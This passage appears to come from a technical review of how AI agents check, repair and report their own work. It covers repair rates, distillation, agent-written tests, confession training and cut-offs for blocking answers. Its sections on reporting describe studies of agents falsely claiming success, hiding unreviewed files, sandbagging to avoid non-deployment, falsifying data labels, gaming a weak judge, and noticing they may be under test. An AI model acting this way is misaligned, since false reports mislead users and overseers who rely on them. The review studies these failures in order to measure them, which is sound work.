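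Across the ten agents, the repair rate and the accuracy of the first solutions each have a correlation of 0.98 with final accuracy. Luo and colleagues emphasise the correlation with the repair rate. Stronger models probably do better at both repair and first solutions, and six of the ten agents use models from one family. Some correlation between the repair rate and final accuracy is also inevitable, because every successful repair counts towards final accuracy. The correlation does not show that a developer would gain more from improving repair than from improving the first solution.

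### Errors caught after the first round

The 61.43% covers only the first round of checks, and an agent that finds nothing at first may keep working. Of the 261 replayed solutions from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, about 106 were correct and 155 were wrong. The first checks exposed about 76 of the wrong ones, and the agent repaired about 52 of those. That would give 158 successes, but the agent finished with 206, which suggests that it repaired more of the wrong solutions later.

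Only six of the agent's runs had no replay result, so at least 42 of the extra successes must have come from the roughly 79 wrong solutions that the first checks did not expose. More than half of these apparent misses therefore ended as correct solutions. The agent may have found the errors in later checks, or it may have treated its first complete version as a draft and kept improving it.

A faulty replay could produce the same pattern. If a solution worked in the original run but failed when rebuilt, it would look as if the agent had missed an error and still finished with a correct solution. This could happen when a task depends on timing, random numbers or a program left running in the background. An evaluator can test for it by replaying whole runs to the end and comparing the new scores with the original ones.

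### Weak points in the measurement

The judges are language models, and Luo and colleagues tested them on only 20 records that people had reviewed. The three judges were 87%, 77% and 83% accurate across three questions: whether the agent formed a complete solution, whether it checked that solution, and what the check found. The answer to the first two questions is nearly always yes in this data, so many of the judges' mistakes may be about what the check found. The test did not cover where the first solution appears, and all three judges gave exactly the same location in only 74% of records. Taking the majority answer should remove some mistakes, but not those that the judges share.

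Even a few wrong verdicts by the judges would distort the measured false-veto rate. If the judges recorded the opposite verdict at random in 5% of cases, the true false-veto rate would be about 5% instead of 9%, while error recall would be almost unchanged at 63%. At 90% initial accuracy, veto precision would then be about 59% instead of the 42% calculated above.

The judges also had to record an error whenever the terminal output contradicted the task, even if the agent didn't notice. The 61.43% is therefore the share of errors that the checks exposed, and the agents may have recognised fewer. They may have overlooked some of the "detected" errors that went unrepaired. The rule can also inflate the false-veto rate, because a badly written check may appear to contradict a correct solution, and the judges would then have to record an error even if the agent rightly ignored the check.

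Missing replays are a smaller problem. Luo and colleagues attempted 2,549 replays and obtained valid scores from 2,498. Even if all 51 solutions without a valid score contained errors that the checks had missed, average error recall would fall by only about two percentage points. Another 120 records had no complete solution or no check to evaluate. Such records were most common for Qwen3.6-27B, which produced a complete solution in only 85% of its runs, so its figures leave out many of its failures.

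The official test can also be wrong, as OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified showed. Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index* warns that a task no leading agent can solve is often broken, for example because its instructions conflict with its test.

All ten agents used the same scaffold, the software that carries commands and results between the model and the computer. Harbor's *Terminus-2* documentation describes the scaffold as a neutral test bed with a single tool, an interactive terminal session. Luo and colleagues argue that the agents chose to check their work, since the scaffold's basic prompt does not tell them to. But according to *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026), Terminus-2 ends a task only after the agent has declared it complete in two consecutive turns, which gives the agent another chance to check its work. This probably did little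 to raise the 99.53%, because an agent can run its first check well before it declares the task complete, but it may have led to some of the later repairs.

Other scaffolds explicitly prompt the agent to check its work. *Mixture of Self-Improving Branches For Agent Harness Optimization* (2026) describes one that responds to the agent's first claim of completion with a request to verify, then accepts the next claim without another request. The rate of checking in that scaffold would be weak evidence of how often the model checks its work unprompted.

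Scaffolds also change how well a model performs. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored between 33.9% and 49.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, depending on the scaffold. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that changing the scaffold can also reverse the ranking of models. On 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 solved 57% in the OpenHands scaffold and 30% in PI, while GPT-6 Astra solved 49% in OpenHands and 60% in PI. The rates from Terminus-2 therefore apply only to that scaffold, and a developer who uses another one has to measure them again.

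### Training an agent on its own first solutions

A common way to improve a small agent is to have a stronger one complete tasks, then train the small agent to imitate the full record of that work. Luo and colleagues point out that the small agent then sees only how to check the stronger agent's solutions, which may contain different errors from its own. They propose Student-Conditioned Verification Distillation (SCVD), in which the small agent, or student, works until it has a complete solution. The stronger agent, or teacher, then takes over the same session to check the solution, repair it if necessary and check it again.

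The teacher follows detailed instructions to test the real final product, avoid deriving the expected result from the program under test, and work out whether a failed check reflects a fault in the solution or in the check. Luo and colleagues kept only the sessions that passed the official test, removed the instructions, and trained the student to reproduce the teacher's part. Some of the first solutions were already correct, so the student also saw examples of checking correct work and stopping.

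They trained three Qwen3.5 models this way, with GLM-5.2 as the teacher and about 7,500 sessions for each. For comparison, they trained the same models on the teacher's complete records of the same tasks. The table gives the change from the original model in percentage points, averaged over three test runs.

| Model | TerminalBench2.1: full records | TerminalBench2.1: SCVD | SWE-bench Verified: full records | SWE-bench Verified: SCVD |
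|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | +1.1 | +9.7 | −25.9 | −2.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +8.6 | +16.9 | −6.4 | +2.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | +7.1 | +11.6 | −12.3 | +4.3 |

SCVD did better with every model on the terminal tasks. It also avoided most of the damage that the full records caused on SWE-bench Verified, which was not used in training.

Better checking and repair account for only part of the gain. SCVD also raised the accuracy of first solutions by an average of 5.5 points, although the students never trained on writing them. The net gain after the first solution (repairs minus breakages) grew by 7.2 points, from 19.7 to 27.0. The trained agents turned a correct first solution into a wrong final one in under 2% of runs. These totals do not show whether the students learned to find more errors or fix more of the ones they found.

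The evidence that it helps to start from the student's own solutions is weaker. In a smaller experiment, Qwen3.5-9B solved 33.3% of tasks after training on sessions that began with its own solutions and 29.2% after training on sessions that began with the teacher's. Starting from solutions by two larger Qwen models gave 31.5% and 31.8%. Each result comes from three test runs, with standard deviations of 1.4 to 5.1 points, so the advantage over the larger Qwen models' solutions could easily be chance.

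### Tests that agents write themselves

Coding agents often write small programs to test their own changes, but writing more of them does not seem to solve more problems. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified in a simple scaffold that left testing mostly to the model. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files in 2.4% of its runs and solved 71.8% of the problems. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them in 83.6% of its runs and solved 74.4%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them in 97.6% and solved 63.4%.

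These models differ in many other ways, so Chen and colleagues also changed the prompt for four of them to encourage or discourage writing new test files. Depending on the model, the agents started or stopped writing tests as requested on 36.8% to 93.2% of the problems. The number of problems solved changed by 0 to 13 out of 500, and no change was statistically significant. The cost changed substantially for three models.

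Checking may still be useful despite this result. Chen and colleagues counted only new Python files whose names marked them as tests. An agent that wrote no such files could still run the project's existing tests or try its change directly from the command line. A difference of 13 problems is 2.6 percentage points, so the experiment could also have missed a small benefit, especially for a model that often ignored the new instruction.

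The contents of the files suggest why they may add little. In all five models that wrote enough of them to analyse, commands that print a value outnumbered assertions, which fail if a value differs from the expected one. A printed value reveals an error only if the agent recognises that the value is wrong. The agents ran their tests more often on problems they failed to solve (6.45 times, compared with 4.82 on solved problems), but a similar share of runs ended in an error code on unsolved and solved problems (21% and 20%). An error code can come from a missing package as well as a failed test, so it is a poor indicator of whether the agent's solution is correct.

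Agents' tests may also be wrong. *REAgent* (2026) checked generated tests against the reference fix for each problem. As with SWE-bench's own tests, a test for a bug had to fail before the fix and pass after it, and any other test had to pass both times. When a model wrote tests without guidance, only 12.97% were correct. The paper's method, which adds guidance and repeated attempts, reached 23% to 46%. An evaluator should report separately how many tests reject the reference fix, which causes false vetoes, and how many accept the original bug, which lets errors through.

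Neither study scored the agents' first solutions, so error recall for self-written tests can't be calculated from either one. An evaluator could measure it by using the replay method to start every run from the same saved solutions, with the prompts that encourage or discourage tests.

### Repair when a tool reports the error

An agent that writes its own test has to decide what to look for. In other systems, the agent receives an exact description of the error and only has to fix it. In *CCTU*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 200 tasks with rules about how to use a set of tools, such as the order of calls, the number allowed or the format of the reply. A program checked every step and, when a model broke a rule, returned a detailed explanation and prompted the model to revise.

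Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65.36% of its violations, the highest share of any model, while OpenAI's o3 corrected only 18.57%. Some violations may have been impossible to undo. Exceeding the limit on rounds, for example, ended the task immediately. In the models' reasoning mode, GPT-5.2 solved the most tasks without breaking any rule (18.2%, compared with 14.8% for Claude). Claude broke more rules but recovered from more of its violations, so it led by 34.2% to 24.5% when Ye and colleagues also counted tasks in which the model had corrected its violations.

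Even precise feedback can lead to new errors. Ye and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, in reasoning mode, sometimes changed correct values while fixing an incorrect one.

The amount of detail in the feedback affects which errors remain. Ishay and Lee (2026), in *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, had five models translate logic problems into programs in a formal language and ran each program through a solver. Each model then read the solver's output and chose whether to revise the program or accept it. Average accuracy was 54.6% without revisions and 78.0% with them.

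Almost all the reduction in failures came from programs that the solver could not read. On three sets of puzzles, the four reasoning models' final programs contained these errors:

| Remaining error | Without revisions | With revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Solver could not read the program | 360 | 18 |
| Solver ran out of time | 17 | 9 |
| Solver found no solution | 116 | 104 |
| Solver returned a wrong solution | 117 | 127 |

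A syntax error produces a message that clearly indicates failure. If the solver finds no solution, that result shows that something is wrong but not which rule to change. If the solver returns a wrong solution, the model has to detect the mistake on its own. Some programs probably moved into the last two rows after the model fixed their syntax, so the totals do not show how many logical errors it repaired.

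Ishay and Lee also counted how often the models passed wrong answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro was wrong in 50 of the 989 cases it passed and DeepSeek V3 in 249 of 667, so their pass reliability was 94.9% and 62.7%. Both models are old, but the gap shows that one model can check answers reliably while another checks them poorly using the same solver output.

Repair rates from such studies are comparable only if the studies use the same standard of success. Li and colleagues examined 192 error signals in 20 runs on Terminal-Bench 4. The agents usually responded by diagnosing the problem or making a targeted change, which resolved 116 of 133 signals (87%). Luo and colleagues' terminal-agent study found a much lower repair rate, 49%, but it counted a repair only if the whole task passed the official test, whereas Li and colleagues counted a signal as resolved once that particular failure went away.

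Sometimes an agent receives no error to respond to. PI sets no default time limit on commands, and in 34 runs on two benchmarks the agent's last command never returned. OpenHands stopped 55 runs because the agent kept repeating the same failed action. An evaluator who counted both as failed repairs would confuse agents that received no error message with agents that received one and repeated the action anyway.

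## Testing whether a system reports its past errors truthfully

When an agent finishes a task, the user often has only the agent's report to judge the work by. An evaluator has to score the report separately from the work and from any checks the agent made before finishing, because an agent can honestly report a failure or give a misleading account of good work.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) describes an agent that had to repair a database with missing tables. The agent added code and reported that the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent looked again only after the user complained, and found that its new routine discarded every database command.

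This agent apparently did not know of the error when it wrote its report. A system can also notice an error and leave it out, or report an error it never made. These failures need different remedies, because training a system to be more honest will not reveal errors it has not noticed.

### Matched sessions and two questions

To measure all three failures, the evaluator needs sessions with a verified error and matched control sessions without one. The controls should involve similar tasks and take about as long, so that the system can't use the difficulty of the work to guess that something went wrong.

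The evaluator then questions the system about each finished session. The question can be neutral, such as "Is anything in your work wrong or unfinished?", or accusing, such as "What mistake did you make?" Each question needs its own copy of the session, because an earlier answer may influence a later one.

In the running example, 160 outputs are still wrong after revision. Suppose the evaluator pairs each with one of the 840 correct outputs, and the system names at most one error per report.

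| Score | Neutral question | Accusing question |
|---|---|---|
| Admits an error when there is one | 80/160 = 50% | 136/160 = 85% |
| Names the right error | 64/160 = 40% | 72/160 = 45% |
| Reports an error when there is none | 8/160 = 5% | 96/160 = 60% |

In the sessions with errors, the accusing question produces 56 more admissions than the neutral question, but only 8 more reports that name the right error. It also produces 88 more false reports in the control sessions. If the developer asked it about all 1,000 outputs, it would produce about 640 reports, of which only 72 (11%) would be accurate. The neutral question would produce about 122, of which 64 (52%) would be accurate. An evaluator who tested only sessions with errors and counted any admission as a success would wrongly prefer the accusing question.

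Some replies are neither an admission nor a denial. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses a third category, "other", for replies in which the model refuses to evaluate its earlier response or doesn't state whether it was accurate. These replies should stay in the denominator, because otherwise a model could appear more honest by declining to answer whenever it had made a mistake.

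### Whether the system knew

In the example, the system does not report the right error in 96 sessions when asked the neutral question. To find out why, the evaluator can search each session's record for signs that the system had noticed the error. Suppose that in 24 sessions, the system's written reasoning mentions the error before the session ends. In another 36, a tool displays evidence of the error but the system never comments on it. In the remaining 36, nothing in the record points to the error.

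The first 24 are omissions, and the last 36 are probably errors that the system had not detected. The middle group could be either. Asking the system to look for the mistake would not show which, because it might detect the mistake for the first time while answering.

In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained small models on a puzzle that involves combining four numbers to reach a target, then measured how often the models reported their failed attempts. When a model did not report a failure, the researchers could not tell whether it had recognised the failure. Telling a model that a verifier had found its attempt incorrect did not make its reporting more consistent. Supplying the first words of a report had a larger effect, so lack of evidence was probably not the main reason models left failures unreported in this set-up.

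Researchers have also tried to detect directly whether a model believes what it writes. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 models to hide a behaviour, such as deliberately doing badly at mathematics questions in English. They confirmed from the models' written reasoning that the models knew about the behaviour they denied. A language model that read this reasoning detected the lies with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance. Three detectors that did not read the reasoning scored between 0.50 and 0.65.

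The 0.82 result is inflated because the researchers selected models whose reasoning revealed what they knew. The models were also hiding a trained habit rather than a mistake. Still, the other detectors' weak results suggest that, without a written trace, an evaluator will often be unable to tell whether a model left out an error it knew about or never noticed it.

### False confessions

Cooney and colleagues wrote control questions in the same form as the questions about the hidden behaviour. For a model that secretly assumed the user was female, 78 questions concerned the user's gender and 80 concerned other things, such as the user's age or hair colour. Suppose a model falsely confessed on 8 of 40 control questions, or 20%. With so few questions, the true rate could be from about 10% to 35%. Still, if the model also confessed to a suspected fault 20% of the time, that would be little evidence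 of the fault. Cooney and colleagues also found that Llama 3.3 70B, the model that researchers most often train to hide behaviours, was unreliable at reporting on itself.

A detailed confession can still be unreliable. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) includes a control model trained to imitate a harmless teacher. When questioned, this model described specific, sinister goals that matched no behaviour the researchers had planted in any model. The question largely determined the details. Among 14 models that did have a planted behaviour, confession rates varied greatly with the behaviour and with which of three questions the researchers asked.

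Research on introspection needs the same kind of control. In concept-injection experiments, researchers alter a model's activations to represent some concept and ask the model whether it notices anything unusual. Trials with no injection measure how often it says yes when nothing was altered. These experiments test whether a model can detect a change in its internal state, so success would not show that it can report its mistakes.

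Admissions of error that follow a user's objection also need checking, because models often abandon correct answers when challenged. Yang and colleagues collected 395 claims that coding agents had withdrawn after a user objected, and compared each with the record of the work. For 56 of them (14%), the record did not show what state the work had been in, so some of those claims may have been true.

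As with apparent false vetoes, the evaluator should recheck control sessions in which the system reports an error, because the error may be real.

### Training models to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method for training models to report their own violations. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second output, called a confession, after its main answer. A message asks the model to list every instruction the answer should have followed, assess whether it followed each one, and note any uncertainties or difficult judgements.

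A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated therefore keeps any reward it earned by cheating and gains more by admitting it. The method needs no labels showing whether the answer followed the instructions.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, even where the count was wrong. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

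Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the average probability that the model broke an instruction and did not confess was 4.4%. This is a share of all responses, so the share of violations the model did not confess depends on how often it broke instructions. That share would be about 9% if it broke them in half of its responses, and 44% if it broke them in a tenth. The 4.4% also excludes false confessions, in which the model reported breaking instructions it had followed.

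*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares confessions before and after a newer version of the training. When the bad behaviour had not occurred, the model usually denied it or did not mention it even before training, so training changed little. When the behaviour had occurred, training made the model more likely to name it as the reason it had failed an instruction, instead of saying it was unsure.

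Results appeared to get worse on one test, which involved sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). The prompt included a warning that developers would not deploy a model that scored above 50%. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted giving wrong answers but left out that it had done so to avoid a high score. An evaluator who counted any admission would have treated these as full confessions.

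OpenAI found that almost all the missed violations occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not realised that it had made a mistake. This seriously limits error reporting. In the running example, the self-check had passed 80 of the 160 outputs that ended up wrong. If the system believed those outputs were correct, an honest confession would not mention the errors. It might also miss the other 80 if the system believed its revision had worked.

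### Why confession might or might not stay honest

The argument for confession training is that it can reward a model for admitting that it cheated. Barak and colleagues give the example of a programming task that a model has a 10% chance of solving properly and a 50% chance of passing by cheating. Cheating earns more reward on the task. But if the judge accepts an honest confession more than 50% of the time and a lie only 50% of the time, the model earns more reward on the confession by being honest.

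They support this with an experiment in which a weak model judged both the answers and the confessions. The judge was bad at counting words, and the model being trained learned to fool it with its answers. The trained model's confessions still became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all of its failures.

However, word counts are easy to verify once someone points out the problem. If a judge would discover an omitted subtle flaw only 2% of the time, but would misread an honest explanation of it as inaccurate 5% of the time, the model would earn more reward by leaving it out. A model might also learn to confess minor faults and stay silent about a major one that the judge would not find. The experiment does not test these cases. Barak and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, that a model may answer questions honestly without revealing problems nobody thought to ask about.

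Training the same model to confess could also change its ordinary behaviour. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to produce the honest reports. The adapter is switched off while the model does its main work, so training it cannot change the main answers. The evaluator still has to test whether the reports are true.

### Agents that claim success

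Agents often report success without being asked about errors. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' claims with the final state of the software they were using. In 616 of 1,730 failed runs of simulated customer-service work, the agent ended by falsely claiming to have completed an action. In 753 it admitted the failure, and the other 361 were ambiguous.

The rate of false claims was 45% among failures on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks, but only 3% on telecom tasks, where a simulated user could check the result independently. This suggests that outside checking discourages false claims, though the tasks differed in other ways. Advani labelled the closing messages by searching for phrases, and these labels agreed with human labels in 91.5% of 200 cases.

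Five language models that judged the full records were poor at spotting these false claims. None exceeded an AUROC of 0.65, even when given the task's exact requirements, because they tended to accept confident closing messages as true. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on unfamiliar tasks. An evaluator therefore needs to check the final state of the software instead of asking another model whether the agent succeeded.

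In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested twelve recent models on five file-review tasks, such as a security audit. The researchers prompted each agent to report how it had scoped its review. All the files fitted within the models' input limits, and the researchers counted a file as covered if the agent saw even one line unique to it.

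The agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs. They explicitly claimed a complete review in 409 of those runs, left the gap unmentioned in 213 and admitted it in 152. They therefore failed to disclose the gap in 80.4% of incomplete runs, with rates ranging from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Counting only explicit claims would miss most of these cases for Grok 4.6, which claimed a complete review in 10% of its incomplete runs but left the gap unmentioned in another 66%.

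Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had covered every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 77%, so an honest report was not a sign of better work, although it did warn the user to look further.

Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to require thorough review because simpler ones did not reliably produce overclaiming, so the rates do not describe agents' work in general. They also did not score whether agents that had covered every file falsely said they had missed some, so a model that always warned that its review might be incomplete could look honest. Each agent had access to the record of opened files, but some may have lost track of it, so the results do not distinguish deliberate omissions from ignorance.

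The best estimate for ordinary use comes from Yang and colleagues, who sampled 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37%). The sample covers all kinds of work, including successful tasks, and some of the unsupported claims may have been true. They also separately collected claims that agents had withdrawn. Of those they could classify, 69% overstated the task's success. Dealing with each problem took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user.

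These rates have different denominators, so they cannot be ranked against each other:

| Source | What counted | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advani, customer service | Claimed an action that had not happened | 1,730 failed runs | 35.6% |
| Advani, personal apps | Recorded "success" | 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status | 75.8% |
| Smyth and colleagues | Claimed a full review or hid the gap | 774 incomplete reviews | 80.4% |
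| Yang and colleagues | At least one false or unsupported claim | 435 reports on all kinds of work | 37.2% |

The personal-app figure comes from old models such as GPT-4o. It excludes agents that stopped without recording a status and agent designs that always recorded success.

### Disclosure in recent system cards

Developers now publish some measurements of this kind when they release a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes coding tasks chosen to provoke false reports about, for example, completed actions or checks. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. In another test, the model needed to search for information but the search tool was unavailable. Sol left this out of its final message ten times as often as Astra.

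The ratios show improvement but not how often a user would be misled. A fourfold difference could mean 40% against 10%, or 4% against 1%. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor raised low-severity flags on 13.62% of Astra's responses and 19.46% of Sol's. These flags cover other kinds of misbehaviour as well as overstated success.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100 runs. When questioned afterwards, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims or withheld a correction. In 50.6% of samples at the highest effort, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test. Apollo warned that the low rate of misbehaviour was therefore not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

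Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models also include scores for false claims of completion, according to Smyth and colleagues. According to the card for Claude Opus 5, the model can pass on claims from subagents (agents working under it) without verifying them. The model may then sincerely report success on work that failed, so a test of its honesty would not reveal the problem.

Truthful reporting in one version of a model may not carry over to the next, even if accuracy stays the same. Feng and colleagues repeated the same training 20 times on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, starting from a version that already reported failures and rewarding it only for solving the puzzle. The final models solved 34% to 49% of the puzzles but admitted 26% to 90% of their failures. Across 19 training runs of a 7-billion-parameter model, the final models falsely claimed success on 2% to 59% of the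 failed attempts they finished.

The researchers reduced this variation by penalising each model for drifting from its starting behaviour on failed attempts. The penalty lowered puzzle accuracy in the smaller model and slightly raised it in the larger one. Both models are far smaller than current commercial systems, whose training may also reward honest reports directly. Even so, a developer who retrains a system and checks only its accuracy could easily miss a change in how often it admits failure.

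## Deciding when a self-check may block or revise an answer

Blocking outputs that fail a self-check prevents some errors but also withholds some correct work. Before choosing a cut-off, the developer has to decide how harmful it is to release an error and how harmful it is to withhold a correct answer.

### Setting a cut-off from costs

Let *M* be how much worse it is to release a wrong output than to block it, and *V* how much worse it is to block a correct output than to release it. If an output has a probability *p* of being correct, releasing it costs (1 − *p*) × *M* on average, and blocking it costs *p* × *V*. Blocking is cheaper when

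*p* < *M* ÷ (*M* + *V*)

Suppose a released error does nine times as much harm as a false veto, so *M* = 9 and *V* = 1. The cut-off is then 0.9. The system should block even an output that is 85% likely to be correct, because the average harm is 1.35 from releasing it and 0.85 from blocking it.

In the earlier calibration example, the system gave a confidence of 0.55 to 100 outputs, 0.75 to 150, 0.85 to 250 and 0.95 to 500. With a cut-off of 0.9, it releases only the last group. It blocks 170 of the 200 wrong outputs and 330 of the 800 correct ones, so the false-veto rate is 41%. Blocking a correct output costs 1 and releasing a wrong one costs 9, so the total cost is 330 × 1 + 30 × 9 = 600. Releasing everything would cost 1,800 and blocking everything would cost 800, so with these costs the cut-off is worth using despite the correct work it rejects.

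Miscalibration changes the decision only when it moves an output across the cut-off. The system in the example was overconfident at every level, but the observed accuracies (40%, 60%, 80% and 94%) were on the same side of 0.9 as the stated confidences, so it made the right choice for each group. If *M* were 5, the cut-off would be 0.83, and the system would release the 250 outputs with a stated confidence of 0.85. Only 80% of those are correct, so releasing them would result in a loss of 250, compared with 200 for blocking them.

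The loss can be larger when *M* is 9. If outputs with a stated confidence of 0.95 were right only 80% of the time, releasing each one would produce an average loss of 1.8, compared with 0.8 for blocking it. Underconfidence can lead a system to block outputs it should release. If outputs with a stated confidence of 0.85 were right 95% of the time, blocking each one would produce an average loss of 0.95, compared with 0.45 for releasing it. In both cases, the developer can apply the cut-off to the accuracy observed at each confidence level.

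The same rule works for a self-check that gives only a verdict. In the running example, 25% of vetoed outputs and 90.5% of passed outputs are correct. The system should follow the verdicts only if the cut-off lies between those two figures, which means that releasing an error must be between a third as bad and 9.5 times as bad as vetoing a correct output. Below that range, the system should release everything, and above it, the system should block everything until the developer has a better check.

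### When selective revision raises accuracy

The earlier break-even condition set a minimum for veto precision. To state it for error recall (*R*) and the false-veto rate (*F*) instead, let *a* be baseline accuracy, *r* the repair rate and *d* the damage rate. Under the accuracy identity, the system repairs (1 − *a*) × *R* × *r* of all outputs and breaks *a* × *F* × *d* of them, so accuracy rises when

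*R* ÷ *F* > (*a* × *d*) ÷ [(1 − *a*) × *r*]

The left side describes the self-check, and the right side is the requirement it has to meet. The self-check in the running example has a ratio of 60% ÷ 5% = 12. Since the repair and damage rates are equal, the requirement is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 at a baseline accuracy of 80% and 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19 at 95%. The self-check therefore passes easily at 80% but fails at 95%.

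At 95%, the developer could meet the requirement by reducing the false-veto rate to just under 3.2%, with recall still at 60%.

The condition gives repairs and breakages equal weight. Zhang proposes multiplying breakages by a factor λ when they matter more, and also subtracting a penalty for the extra computation. The required ratio then rises in proportion to λ. In the running example, revision makes 60 repairs and 20 breakages at 80% accuracy, so it stops being worthwhile once a breakage counts three times as much as a repair. Zhang's experiments used only λ = 1 and included no penalty for computation.

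Meeting the ratio doesn't guarantee that revision is useful. If the system vetoes only the few outputs it is most doubtful about, *R* ÷ *F* can be very high, but almost nothing changes. *The Calibration Floor*, by Chen and colleagues, therefore also requires an accuracy gain of at least one percentage point. In a simulated case with a baseline accuracy of 74%, a repair rate of 28% and a damage rate of 96%, a confidence score with an AUROC of 0.80 could meet the required ratio of 9.8 but raise accuracy by at most 0.26 percentage points.

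The "calibration floor" is the lowest AUROC that would allow a one-point gain, calculated from the baseline accuracy and the repair and damage rates. Despite the name, AUROC measures discrimination rather than calibration. The calculation excludes answers that merely became readable, because counting them would have made the floor far too easy to meet.

The test covered 25 combinations of model and task, with models of up to 12 billion parameters. Four combinations met the condition for a one-point gain, and three of them could reach it on held-out questions. Five combinations that failed the condition could also reach that gain, but only narrowly. In most of these cases, revising every answer would have done about as well as using a gate.

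Only one combination of model and dataset, Qwen3.5 9B on TriviaQA, had both a good enough confidence score and something to gain from choosing which answers to revise. The best of five scores there had an AUROC of 0.767, above the 0.710 needed. But a gate using a score chosen in advance gained only 0.5 points on the held-out questions over the better of always revising and never revising, and it was not significantly better than revising the same number of answers at random.

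The other combinations failed for two reasons. In all six with the smallest models, perfectly choosing which answers to revise could have helped in some cases, but the confidence scores were too weak to guide that choice. On ARC-Challenge, for example, the 0.8-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.646 and needed 0.836. The larger models changed so few readable answers that choosing perfectly could have gained at most 3.6 points, and usually close to none. A better self-check would not help those models until revision produced more good changes. Chen and colleagues describe this part of their study as exploratory.

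### Never, always or selectively revising

A developer can also keep every first answer or revise every one. Zhang compared these two policies with a learned gate across 82 combinations of model and task. The gate was a classifier that predicted whether revision would help or harm, using information from the first answer such as confidence, format and whether the scoring program could read it.

| Model and task | Never revise | Always revise | Learned gate |
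|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, Corr2Cause | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 77.8% | 71.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Corr2Cause | 81.7% | 40.4% | 80.5% |

Selection made the biggest difference for Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, where it turned a large loss into a gain. If all three figures cover the same 3,270 questions, the gate produced a net gain of about 170 correct answers, while revising everything produced a net loss of about 278. Revision must therefore have repaired at least 170 wrong answers and, when applied to everything, broken at least 448 of the 2,643 answers that were correct at first.

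With Qwen3-Coder, always revising would have raised accuracy by 27.6 points, but the gate left accuracy the same as with no revision. Either it never revised, or it fixed as many answers as it broke. A developer who compared the gate only with the first answers would think it harmless. With Llama, the same comparison would make the gate look excellent because accuracy rose by 26 points, but the gate added only 0.6 points over always revising. A gate therefore needs to beat both never revising and always revising.

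Zhang's procedure chose one policy for each of 82 combinations. It chose the gate for 50, always revising for 22 and never revising for 10. In 10 of the 82 cases, the chosen policy was less accurate than the first answers. The gates also reduced the number of tokens used for revision, by a median of 56.5% on BoolQ, 30% on GSM8K and 2% on Corr2Cause.

These results are exploratory. Zhang could not confirm that all the gates were tested on questions that were not used to choose their cut-offs. Some of the earlier training programs searched for cut-offs on the same data they used for validation, which tends to exaggerate a gate's benefit. Zhang also did not test whether a gate trained for one model or task works for another.

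This may explain why selection looks more useful in Zhang's study than in the study by Chen and colleagues, who held back half of the questions until they had set the cut-off. Zhang's gates also had information on whether an answer was unreadable. Part of their benefit may have come from sending those answers back for another attempt, which Chen and colleagues would not count as a repair.

### Limiting false vetoes over a whole run

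A developer may want to stop an agent's failing run early, but a run may take dozens of steps. If the system checks after every step and stops at the first bad score, each check is another chance to stop a run that would have succeeded. A cut-off with a low false-veto rate at any one step can therefore have a high false-veto rate over the whole run.

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that limits the share of successful runs the system ever stops. The method works with any checker that scores each step, including the agent itself, although the experiments used separate models as checkers. The developer first collects runs with known outcomes and splits them into two sets.

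1. On the first set, the developer trains a simple classifier for each step. It uses the scores so far to estimate *g*, the probability that the run will succeed. If *π* is the share of all runs that succeed, the evidence against the run is [(1 − *g*) ÷ *g*] × [*π* ÷ (1 − *π*)].
2. On the second set, the developer keeps only the successful runs and records the highest evidence value that each one reached at any step.
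3. The developer sorts these maximum values and chooses one near the top as the threshold.
4. In use, the system stops a run as soon as its evidence exceeds the threshold.

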